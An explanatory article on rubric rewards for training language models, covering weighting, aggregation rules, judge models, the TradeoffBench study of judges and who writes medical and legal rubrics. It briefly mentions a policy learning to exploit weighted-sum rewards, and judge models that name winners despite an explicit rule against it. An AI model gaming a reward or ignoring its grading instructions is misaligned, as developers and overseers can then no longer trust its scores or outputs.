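# Rubric Rewards: Whose Judgment They Encode and Whether They Can Supervise Models Stronger Than Their Authors

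## What is a rubric reward?

A rubric reward is a score that developers use to train a language model. A second model produces the score by checking the first model's answers against a list of written criteria, called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement. A teacher who marks essays with a points sheet does much the same thing by hand. The method is meant for tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as giving medical advice or writing a long scientific explanation.

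Rubric rewards are appealing because training on automatic checks has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, points out that the property that makes these checks reliable also limits them to questions with clean, checkable outcomes. Rubrics are an attempt to extend this kind of training to other questions. But somebody has to decide what a good answer contains and how much each part counts, often on matters where experts disagree. The models in training also keep improving, so at some point the people who wrote the criteria, and the model that applies them, may know less than the model they are grading.

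The model being trained is called the policy. Each item on the rubric is a criterion, and whoever chose the criteria and their weights (a person, a team or another model) is the rubric author. The model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion is the judge, also called a "verifier" or "grader" in some papers.

### The training loop

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, roughly word fragments, and picks each piece at random according to probabilities that it computes. Put the same question to it sixteen times and you get sixteen different answers, some better than others. Reinforcement learning makes use of that variation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions in this way:

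1. They took a prompt from the training set.
2. The policy wrote 16 answers to it.
3. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, checked each answer against the rubric for that prompt.
4. An aggregation rule turned the judge's findings on each answer into a single number, the reward.
5. A training algorithm adjusted the policy's internal parameters so that the better-scoring answers became more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.

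The loop then repeated with new prompts, for 300 updates in all. The policy never receives the rubric or a reference answer, so the criteria affect it only through the score.

The last step used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes the group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number is the answer's "advantage", which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

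So the absolute level of the reward hardly matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". If all sixteen answers are poor but one scores slightly higher than the rest, GRPO still reinforces that one. The rubric has to correctly rank the answers that the policy actually writes.

### From verdicts to a score

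Gunjal and colleagues give the reward as a normalised weighted sum:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *ŷ* is the policy's answer to it. The rubric has *k* criteria; *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the judge's verdict on it, 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The numerator adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and the denominator adds up all the weights. With positive weights, the reward runs from 0 to 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria counts for no more than a prompt with seven. An automatic check in mathematics is the special case of a single criterion with weight 1, which is that the answer matches the known solution.

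One of their medical rubrics shows how specific the criteria can be. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The two criteria with the top weight of 5 require the answer to apply the standard formula and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has weight 4, and an optional remark on what the patient's base deficit indicates has weight 2. A "pitfall" criterion with weight −1 covers answers that give the full calculated dose without mentioning the danger of correcting too fast.

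A verdict can be a score instead of a yes or no. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per criterion to reduce noise. Language models are bad at counting, so for mechanical criteria, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the researchers also ran a small program and included its result in the average. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation instead of the loop above. They had the policy write two answers to each prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, and trained it to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

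Both of these schemes use explicit aggregation, in which the judge rules on each criterion and a fixed formula combines the rulings. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the entire rubric, with labels such as "essential" or "optional" on the criteria, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Their instructions told the judge to consider the criteria "holistically". The judge therefore decides how much each criterion counts, and nobody can calculate the rating from a set of verdicts as they can under explicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues got somewhat better results from the implicit version and found fixed weights hard to tune, though easier to interpret.

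Rubric rewards can also use formulas other than a weighted sum. Wolfe describes a project called Rubicon that added a veto, so that failing a critical criterion cancels the credit from all the others. It also added diminishing returns, so that an answer can't accumulate reward by excelling on only one criterion.

### A baby with a fever

An invented case shows how much can hang on one number. A parent writes that their baby has a fever and asks what to do. The rubric has four criteria:

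| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Send to urgent care | 10 |
| Advise fluids | 4 |
| Explain how to take a temperature | 3 |
| Ask the baby's age | 3 |

The weights add up to 20. An answer that only tells the parent to go to urgent care now meets just the first criterion and scores 10/20. Another answer suggests fluids, explains the thermometer and asks how old the baby is, but never mentions urgent care. It scores (4 + 3 + 3)/20, which is also 10/20, so both answers get the same reward.

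Now move the first weight by a single point:

| Weight on urgent care | Urgent care only | The other three only | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9/19 ≈ 0.47 | 10/19 ≈ 0.53 | The other three |
| 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 | Neither |
| 11 | 11/21 ≈ 0.52 | 10/21 ≈ 0.48 | Urgent care |

Under GRPO, even a difference of 0.05 can matter a great deal. Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers, eight of each kind. With a weight of 10, every answer gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a known drawback of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) describes. With a weight of 11, the rewards differ slightly, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is just as small, so the advantages are +1 for the urgent-care answers and −1 for the others. With a weight of 9, the signs are reversed. In a group like this one, the advantages depend only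 on whether the weight is below, at or above 10, so a weight of 19 would give the same advantages as a weight of 11.

Real groups are more mixed. If one of the sixteen answers meets all four criteria, it scores 1.0 and is reinforced far more strongly than the others, which is presumably what the rubric author wanted. The exact weights matter most when no answer meets all four and the policy has only partial answers to learn from.

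### Training on preferences instead

The older way to train on open-ended tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the score comes from people's choices. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to score any answer, so that the gap between two answers' scores reflects the odds of a rater preferring one to the other. The training loop then uses this score in place of a rubric reward.

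A rater who compares the two fever answers only picks one. She may think that a feverish baby is an emergency, or she may like the second answer's tone, but the ranking doesn't record her reason. Nobody has to write down that urgent care is worth 10 and fluids 4. The rankings for 33,000 prompts do imply some relative weights, but these are very hard to recover. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI* that even when a developer publishes such labels, no one can feasibly summarise their combined effect.

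Preference training also has rules. The OpenAI researchers wrote detailed instructions for the contractors and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, their rule was to prioritize helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. These rules were broad, though, and the raters judged each case individually, whereas an explicit rubric needs a number for every criterion.

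Gunjal and colleagues argue that preference-based reward models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. When the standard changes, the developer has to collect new comparisons, while a rubric author can edit a line of text. But raters can reward qualities that a rubric misses because nobody thought to list them.

### From principles to checklists

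Rubric rewards developed from *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten general principles, chosen, they write, "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". A model used a principle to compare pairs of answers, and a preference model trained on those comparisons supplied the reward. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether a single general principle could replace a long list, and concluded that both have value. Such principles apply to every prompt, and criteria for individual prompts came later. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, Cook and colleagues had a model extract a checklist from each instruction in 2024. In 2025 physicians wrote prompt-specific criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and both *Checklists Are Better Than Reward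 Models For Aligning Language Models* and *Rubrics as Rewards* used prompt-specific criteria as training signals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, except that developers fix a constitution before they see any prompt and fit a rubric to each prompt. The newest systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues generate and revise their own rubrics during training.

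### Who decides what

Before the loop can run, somebody has to choose the prompts, criteria, weights, aggregation rule and judge. The table shows who usually makes these choices and how they were made in the main experiments of two of the projects above.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Gunjal and colleagues | *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
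| Prompts | The developers, by picking a dataset | About 40,000 questions from public medical and science collections | 130,000 instructions from real users' chats with AI models |
| Criteria | Domain experts, or a model under the developers' instructions | GPT-4o and o3-mini, working from a reference answer (a known good answer) | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, working from the ways in which sample answers might fail; the researchers added one criterion to every list |
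| Weights | The rubric author, sometimes with the developers' numbers on top | The models chose labels; the researchers gave each label a number | The same model, from 0 to 100; the researchers gave their own criterion 100 |
| Aggregation | The developers | Weighted sum, or one overall rating | Weighted average |
| Judge | The developers | gpt-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, plus small programs |

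Experts appear only once in the second column, and they wrote none of the criteria in these main experiments. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues did train a policy on the physicians' criteria from HealthBench. The main reason for not using experts is cost, which Chen and colleagues call prohibitive and identify as the direct motive for having models write rubrics. The developers influence the rubric in every row, even if only by instructing the model that writes it.

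The weights in *Rubrics as Rewards* show how these decisions interact. The paper's instructions for writing medical rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the answer invalid. For explicit aggregation, the researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An answer that misses an essential criterion, and is therefore invalid by definition, can make up the whole loss by meeting one important criterion and one optional one, which produces the same kind of tie as in the fever example.

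## Which value choices does a rubric settle, and which does it leave to the judge?

Setting a rubric's weights is a value choice, and so is the author's earlier choice of which criteria to list and how to word them. Someone also has to decide whether credit on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. The judge decides whatever these choices leave open.

### Choosing and wording the criteria

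The fever rubric has no criterion for calming the parent, so an answer earns nothing for it, just as if the rubric author had given that criterion a weight of zero. Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether it should count. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, in which a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third assures the user that they are healthy. The best answer depends on how one ranks accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety. A rubric author who lists only the first two has more or less ruled out the reassuring answer before setting any weights.

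When models write the rubrics, the developers' instructions can leave a value choice open. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing models to include an optional criterion on conciseness "if brevity is valued", without specifying whose preference counts.

The wording of a criterion determines how strict it is. A judge could mark "Send to urgent care" as met or unmet when an answer tells the parent to go if the fever hasn't dropped by morning, or when it gives separate advice for newborns and older babies without asking the baby's age. The rubric author can write "tells the parent to go now" instead, which settles the first case but not the second. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that wording can never settle every case, because a clearly stated principle can still leave open which features of a case matter and how broadly to read the principle.

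If the judge gives partial scores, someone also has to set a pass mark. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats a score below 0.5 as a failure and a score from 0.5 up to 1 as partial satisfaction. The judge could score the "by morning" answer above or below 0.5.

### What a weight does

Developers sometimes choose weights by experiment. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training AI agents to act safely, gives each dimension of its rubric a weight between 0 and 3. The researchers picked the weights separately for each type of training data with an ablation study, trying different settings and comparing the results. Harmless requests, for example, could have a different balance of safety and usefulness. But an experiment can identify the best weights only after somebody has decided what balance counts as best. A developer could train on the fever rubric with weights of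 9, 10 and 11 and keep the version that tests best, but whoever designed the test would have to decide whether urgent care outweighs the other three criteria.

A criterion's effect on the reward may also differ from its written weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal amounts to the reward even when the judge correctly separates answers that meet a criterion from answers that don't. Suppose the fever judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. On urgent care, it gives 0.9 to answers that meet the criterion and 0.6 to answers that don't, perhaps because those still sound cautious. On fluids, it gives 0.9 and 0.1. Meeting the urgent care criterion then raises the weighted total by 10 × 0.3 = 3, while meeting the fluids criterion raises it by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so fluids count for slightly more even though the rubric gives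 urgent care two and a half times the weight.

### Whether credit can make up for a failure

A weighted sum lets a high score on any criterion make up for a low score on another, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can learn to exploit this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* instead uses a gate, which works like Rubicon's veto but also sets the reward to zero if an answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Checklists used for testing often have a simpler rule that an answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

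The fever answers show how much this choice matters. The criteria, the weights and the judge's verdicts are the same in every row:

| Rule | Urgent care only | The other three only |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, but zero without urgent care | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pass only with all four criteria | Fail | Fail |
| Pass with at most one criterion missing | Fail | Pass |

The last rule sounds only slightly looser than the one above it, but it passes the answer that never mentions urgent care. The gate gets this pair right, but it also gives a thoughtful answer that omits urgent care the same score as gibberish, so the policy gets no credit for anything else in that answer.

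### When a rubric picks no winner

Now suppose that the rubric author lists the four fever criteria and stops there, with no weights and no rule for conflicts. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a test for whether such a rubric decides between two answers, A and B. For each criterion, write +1 if A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal. Call this list *x*. Let *W* be the set of weightings that the rubric permits, where the weights in each weighting *w* add up to 1. A's lead over B under a given weighting is the weighted sum *w·x*, and the utility interval runs from the smallest possible lead to the largest:

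$$\left[\min_{w \in W} w \cdot x,\ \max_{w \in W} w \cdot x\right]$$

If the whole interval lies above zero, A scores higher under every permitted weighting, and if it lies below zero, B does. If the interval includes zero, the rubric doesn't settle the choice between A and B.

One example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B gives one short recommendation.

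| Criterion | A | B | Weight, version 1 | Weight, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.30. Under the second, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.70. If the rubric allows both weightings and everything between them, A's score minus B's can fall anywhere from −0.40 to +0.40. Anyone who picks a winner is therefore adding their own view of whether travellers want options or a decision.

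In the fever case, the urgent-care answer wins on one criterion and loses on three. Its lead is the weight on urgent care minus all the other weights, or 2*w* − 1, where *w* is urgent care's share of the total. If the rubric doesn't restrict the weights, the lead can be anything from −1 to +1. If the rubric author adds that urgent care is the most important criterion, its share could still be as low as a quarter, so the lead can be anything from −0.5 to +1 and either answer could still win. A stronger statement, that urgent care outweighs the other three criteria together, would settle the matter. A label such as "essential" or "most important" therefore ranks the criteria but may not determine how to trade them off.

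A rubric author can give each criterion a range of possible weights instead of an exact weight or none at all. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons of AI conversations on four criteria, one of which is trust, ethics and safety. Requiring every weight to lie between 0.20 and 0.40 settled all 756 conflicts in which three criteria favoured one answer and the fourth favoured the other. When they instead let safety count for as much as 0.55, the limits still settled 518 of the conflicts but left open all 238 in which safety alone favoured the other answer. The second set of limits expresses a view about safety that anyone can see.

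An evaluation can leave a conflict between two answers undecided, but a training reward has to be a number. A third fever answer might send the parent to urgent care and also suggest fluids. Under any positive weights, it would score higher than the answer that only sends the parent to urgent care, but both would conflict with the answer that meets the other three criteria. To leave both conflicts undecided, the developer would have to give all three answers the same reward, even though one of the urgent-care answers is better than the other. The reward therefore always includes some trade-off, which comes from the weights under explicit aggregation and from the judge under implicit aggregation.

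### Judges that pick one anyway

Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that names a winner without stating the premise it needs. To measure it, they built TradeoffBench from small synthetic tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. A program can check each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word.

In the main test, the judges received only a list showing which answer did better on each criterion, without the answers themselves, and a complete rule for using the list. They were to pick an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they were to return "underdetermined". The instructions banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

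Six open-weight models, all with reasoning switched off, gave the right verdict on all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 pairs with no difference. But on the 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner anyway at rates ranging from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

The researchers then swapped the positions of the two answers. The six judges had named 2,233 winners in the original order, and only 577 of those picks, about a quarter, stayed the same after the swap. All 577 went to the answer that had won more criteria, matching the majority rule that the instructions had banned. On 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first, both times.

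Settling a conflict between criteria by majority vote is itself a value choice, because it gives every criterion the same weight. In the fever case, the answer that never mentions urgent care would win by three criteria to one.

### What better reasoning can't add

Switching on reasoning nearly eliminated the fault. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on lists of this kind.

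The judges differed more when they had to read the answers themselves. They were given the same rule and 200 conflicts, each shown in both orders. Qwen3-8B broke the rule by naming a winner in 84 of the 400 trials, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 31, and the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol never did. On ordinary chat answers, GPT-6.1-sol also applied the rule faithfully to its own criterion scores, though those scores often differed from the human raters'. So a strong judge can follow a trade-off rule on real text if it is given one.

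Pan and colleagues then removed the rule and asked GPT-6.1-sol for an overall assessment of the same synthetic answers, still allowing "underdetermined" as a verdict. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, although its own findings on the criteria conflicted every time. In 119 of the 176, it gave no premise that would justify the choice. It was much more likely to pick a winner when the majority was larger, doing so in 8 of 148 cases where each answer had won one criterion and in 23 of 24 where the split was four to one. The output format also changed, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

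More reasoning can't settle a conflict between criteria if the rubric doesn't specify how to weigh them. Suppose a judge knows for certain that one fever answer mentions urgent care and nothing else, while the other covers everything except urgent care. These facts don't determine which answer is better. The judge also needs a premise, such as that urgent care outweighs the other three criteria together. Better reasoning can find the conflict and work out what follows from a premise, but it can't derive the premise from a rubric that is equally compatible with the opposite one.

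A capable judge can sometimes supply a priority that the rubric leaves out. Most doctors would presumably put the emergency first, and a model that has read enough medicine can guess that the rubric's author would too. In a case that clear, the guess is probably right, and a judge that insisted on "underdetermined" would be useless. But that priority comes from the judge's training and appears nowhere in the rubric. Where people disagree, there may be no common view to guess. Among 23 conflicts in which four human raters agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, Pan and colleagues found four in which raters with identical criterion scores chose opposite winners.

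Listing more principles doesn't remove the problem either. Buyl and colleagues took two datasets of human preferences and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted on roughly 15–20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues say that adding principles would leave fewer pairs on which no principle favours either answer, but would probably create more conflicts.

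### How much depends on the judge

The TradeoffBench judges differed widely because the choice of model mattered most where the criteria conflicted. When a rubric is specific and has a clear aggregation rule, the judge seems to matter much less. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports from an imaginary security agent that inspects a company's cloud systems for weaknesses. They invented 12 cloud systems and wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with a deliberate flaw. A report passed only if it met every item on a checklist.

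With six hand-written checks per system, about 96% of the correct reports passed. With twelve checks written by the model Claude Opus, about 4% did. Both checklists caught every flawed report. Replacing the judge changed these figures by only a few points:

| Checklist | Correct reports passed, across three judges |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | 96–100% |
| Written by a model | 0–4% |

Most of the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something the task didn't, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access. Even checks that each look reasonable can together fail many correct reports. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass all ten (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

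Asgari and colleagues assign responsibility to checks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the members of a group. It averages what each member adds on joining, over every order in which the members could join. For a checklist where every check must pass, this means the checks that an answer failed share the responsibility equally. The fever answer without urgent care fails one check, which gets full responsibility. The urgent-care-only answer fails three, so each gets a third.

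Whether a check deserves credit for catching a bad answer or blame for failing a good one depends on a person's verdict on the whole answer. A doctor who thinks "go to urgent care now" is a good reply would fault the checks about fluids, thermometers and age for failing it. On a larger set with 36 correct reports, a model-written draft of 92 checks wrongly failed 34 of them, while the 72 hand-written checks wrongly failed one.

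The rule for combining checks into a verdict mattered nearly as much as the checks' content. When the researchers let reports pass with one failed check, the share of correct reports that passed under the model-written draft rubric rose from 5.6% to 69.4% with the same checks.

In these results, the people or models that write the checks and choose the aggregation rule hold most of the authority. When the rubric is vague, that authority returns to the judge. Asgari and colleagues also had the judges rate reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and counted only top scores as a pass. Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Claude Sonnet 56.2% and Claude Opus 79.2%.

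The evidence is thin in places. The main comparison rests on 24 correct reports, and all the judges were Claude models, which may share habits that other models lack. The hand-written checks came from one author, whose team also invented the systems and decided which reports were correct, so the checks were likely to pass most of those reports. The 96% shows that the checks matched the team's standard, but it is little evidence of whether other security experts would accept that standard.

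The researchers repeated part of the test on two public datasets labeled by other people. The first, RAGTruth, tests whether answers stick to their sources. Without a checklist, the judge passed 81% of the answers that human annotators considered faithful. That fell to 41% when answers had to pass all ten general checks written by a model, but was 75% when the judge read the same checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict. Most of the drop therefore came from requiring every check to pass. In SummEdits, a dataset of summaries, the drop was smaller, from 91% to 77%.

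### Can people at least read the rules?

Someone who accepts all of this might still prefer a rubric to a reward model learned from preferences, because only the rubric has written rules that people can read and dispute. A doctor who sees that urgent care has a weight of 10 can point out that this produces a tie and propose 11, or a veto. Anyone can then recalculate the scores.

Learned reward models are only partly opaque, however. Buyl and colleagues looked at pairs of answers on which two principles conflict and counted how often a reward model preferred the answer that followed each one. They used these counts to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players by their wins and losses. An outsider could use this ranking to discover, say, that a reward model tends to put helpfulness ahead of caution. But somebody has to choose the principles first, and another model has to judge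 which answer follows each one. The ranking also shows only a general tendency, so it doesn't explain any particular verdict, and the developer can't correct that tendency by editing a number.

Rubrics have an advantage here, but it shrinks quickly with scale. Even at seven criteria each, the roughly 40,000 rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used would contain about 280,000 criteria, and nobody will read them all. Bai and colleagues' complaint about preference labels therefore applies to rubrics too. Even someone who read every criterion could miss the effective weights or the way small errors multiply.

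Accuracy may not reveal the problem either. The model-written draft in the security study passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the reports in a test set were flawed, the draft's accuracy would be 89%.

The argument is weakest for implicit aggregation, because people can read the criteria but can't see how the judge trades them off, which is probably what they would most want to contest. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles creates a false sense of ethical compliance while annotators or models make the real decisions. Razeghi compares this with the law, where a judge's discretion is acceptable only if open to review, and asks developers to record why one principle overrode another.

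Pan and colleagues propose a similar approach that would be fairly easy to build. The judge scores only the individual criteria. A program then computes the utility interval and records any extra premise that someone adds to settle a conflict. Critics could then challenge a specific decision, if the developer publishes the records with the rubric.

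## Who writes the criteria, and for whom do they speak?

Anyone who wants to dispute a rubric has to know whose judgment went into it. In the large projects that use human-written rubrics, the writers are mostly professionals who were recruited by a company and followed its instructions. Most of these projects were designed to test models, but developers can also train models on the same criteria, as Gunjal and colleagues did with HealthBench.

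### Doctors, lawyers and native speakers

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians were involved. The physicians wrote criteria for particular conversations and assigned points to each criterion, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. A set of 34 "consensus criteria" recurs across many conversations.

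These criteria contain more than medical knowledge. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the requirements in the consensus criteria into factual, procedural and normative (roughly, those that call for a judgment of what is good or appropriate). By majority vote, 70% were normative. This number is rough, because the models agreed only moderately and their individual figures ranged from 71% to 91%. Still, it suggests that the physicians spent much of their effort on what a good answer should do rather than on what is medically true.

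*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project for law and finance at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, checked their résumés and made them pass a qualification test. Lawyers needed an American law degree or its equivalent elsewhere. Finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. The experts wrote 1,100 questions like those they or their clients would ask, then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each. To weight a criterion, the expert chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range, such as 8 to 10 for "critically important".

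Cultural knowledge calls for another kind of expert. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) used native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic from the expert network of their company, Perle AI. The company verified the speakers' credentials, screened them and trained them in its system of criteria. A speaker wrote a question in dialect, worked out the ideal answer and turned it into positive criteria. After seeing a model's answer, the same speaker added penalties for its errors and then graded it, with no second grader.

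### What the company decides first

Before experts write any criteria, the company has usually made choices that limit what they can say. Scale AI took PRBench's initial topics from its own chat service's usage data and then refined them with experts. It discouraged exam-style questions. It also encouraged experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly because this makes a rubric less subjective. For example, a question about notice periods under New York law has a more settled answer than one about how a decent employer would treat a long-serving employee.

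The same goes for HealthBench's seven themes, which include emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and global health. None is about the cost of care. A physician who thinks cost deserves more attention can add a criterion to one of the 5,000 conversations, but that won't change the topics of the others.

PRBench also required each criterion to cover one aspect of the answer, include all the information needed to check it, and be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. These rules are sensible if a model is going to do the checking, but the objectivity rule favours some values over others. A lawyer may think that tact matters most in a reply to a frightened client. Readers will disagree about whether a given reply is tactful, so the lawyer has to leave tact out or replace it with something easier to check, such as whether the reply acknowledges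 the client's worry.

At Perle AI, by contrast, authors first tried each question on a model and revised or discarded any that the model answered perfectly. This makes the test harder, but the resulting rubrics reflect where models fail and may be a poor guide to what Egyptians or Iraqis care about most.

Other people can also overrule the author. At Scale AI, a second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, an automatic check enforced the writing rules, and staff inspected a random sample. Some rubrics still seem to break those rules. A published example about bank liquidity gives 10 points for stating all four steps on a list, which looks like four requirements in one criterion.

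Scale AI then asked independent experts whether each finished criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and the experts agreed 93.9% of the time. This is decent evidence that the criteria make sense to professionals. It's much weaker evidence that the weights are right or the list is complete, because an expert can agree with every criterion and still think the most important one is missing. The clients whose problems inspired the questions had no role in the process that Akyürek and colleagues describe.

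### When a rubric crosses a border

An expert's judgment also depends on where the expert works. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess whether HealthBench would suit Japan. It classed 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the criteria. In one case, a user with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat. A model recommended tofu and natto (fermented soybeans), among other proteins, and failed a criterion that listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Another rubric dealt with the unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid available only on prescription in Japan.

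The 39% figure is uncertain, partly because no Japanese doctor checked the classification. The counts for criteria also add up to exactly 5,000, which is the number of conversations in HealthBench, but HealthBench has almost ten times as many criteria as conversations. The model therefore seems to have classified whole rubrics, so one foreign telephone number may have been enough for it to mark a rubric as needing work.

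In a later study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), physicians helped adapt 79 HealthBench conversations with patients and other lay users. A model drafted changes from Japanese sources, a specialist accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. About a third of the 1,022 criteria in the final version had changed specifically to fit Japanese healthcare.

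The researchers then graded the same answers twice, once with a plain translation of the original criteria and once with the adapted criteria. They used only the 44 conversations that had themselves needed no changes. The judge's verdict flipped 17.7% of the time when a criterion's wording had changed, and 25.5% of the time when the change was specific to Japan. When the wording was identical, the verdict flipped 7.3% of the time, which measures the judge's own inconsistency.

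One of the 44 was about acute chest pain. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated rubric still had a criterion, worth 9 points, that required a Brazilian emergency number. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. Its answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met the criterion as translated, but 48 met it when the Japanese number replaced the Brazilian one.

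The Brazilian criterion was presumably fine for a Brazilian user, but it caused problems when someone translated it for use in Japan. The overall ranking of the models stayed largely stable after the translation, but that doesn't make the rubric safe to train on. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so a policy would learn nothing about calling 119 from a criterion that every answer fails. The translated rubric also penalised answers that didn't tell the user to take aspirin, so the policy would learn to recommend it regardless of whether Japanese doctors agree.

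More than a third of the problems that the physicians corrected were unrelated to Japan or translation. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another gave 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for it. Hisada and colleagues attribute such contradictions to several physicians writing criteria for the same rubric without anyone reconciling them. In such cases, the reward reflects a view that none of those physicians held.

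Some countries now have their own rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a benchmark that experts built from real clinical cases in China. HealthBench adds up points, whereas the Chinese benchmark applies a threshold that an answer has to reach. There's no evidence that Chinese medical values explain the difference, but a team writing its own rubric can reconsider how criteria trade off against each other, as well as local details such as telephone numbers.

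### Should guidelines replace the experts?

One response is to rely less on individual experts. Medicine has clinical guidelines, which committees write after reviewing the evidence, and many doctors would trust these over a colleague's opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion by Mutisya and colleagues that basing evaluations on expert opinion, instead of guidelines with tracked versions, may make physicians disagree more. *GAPS* (2025) objects more broadly that people write and weight HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another, and that nothing formally links the criteria to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from authoritative guidelines instead.

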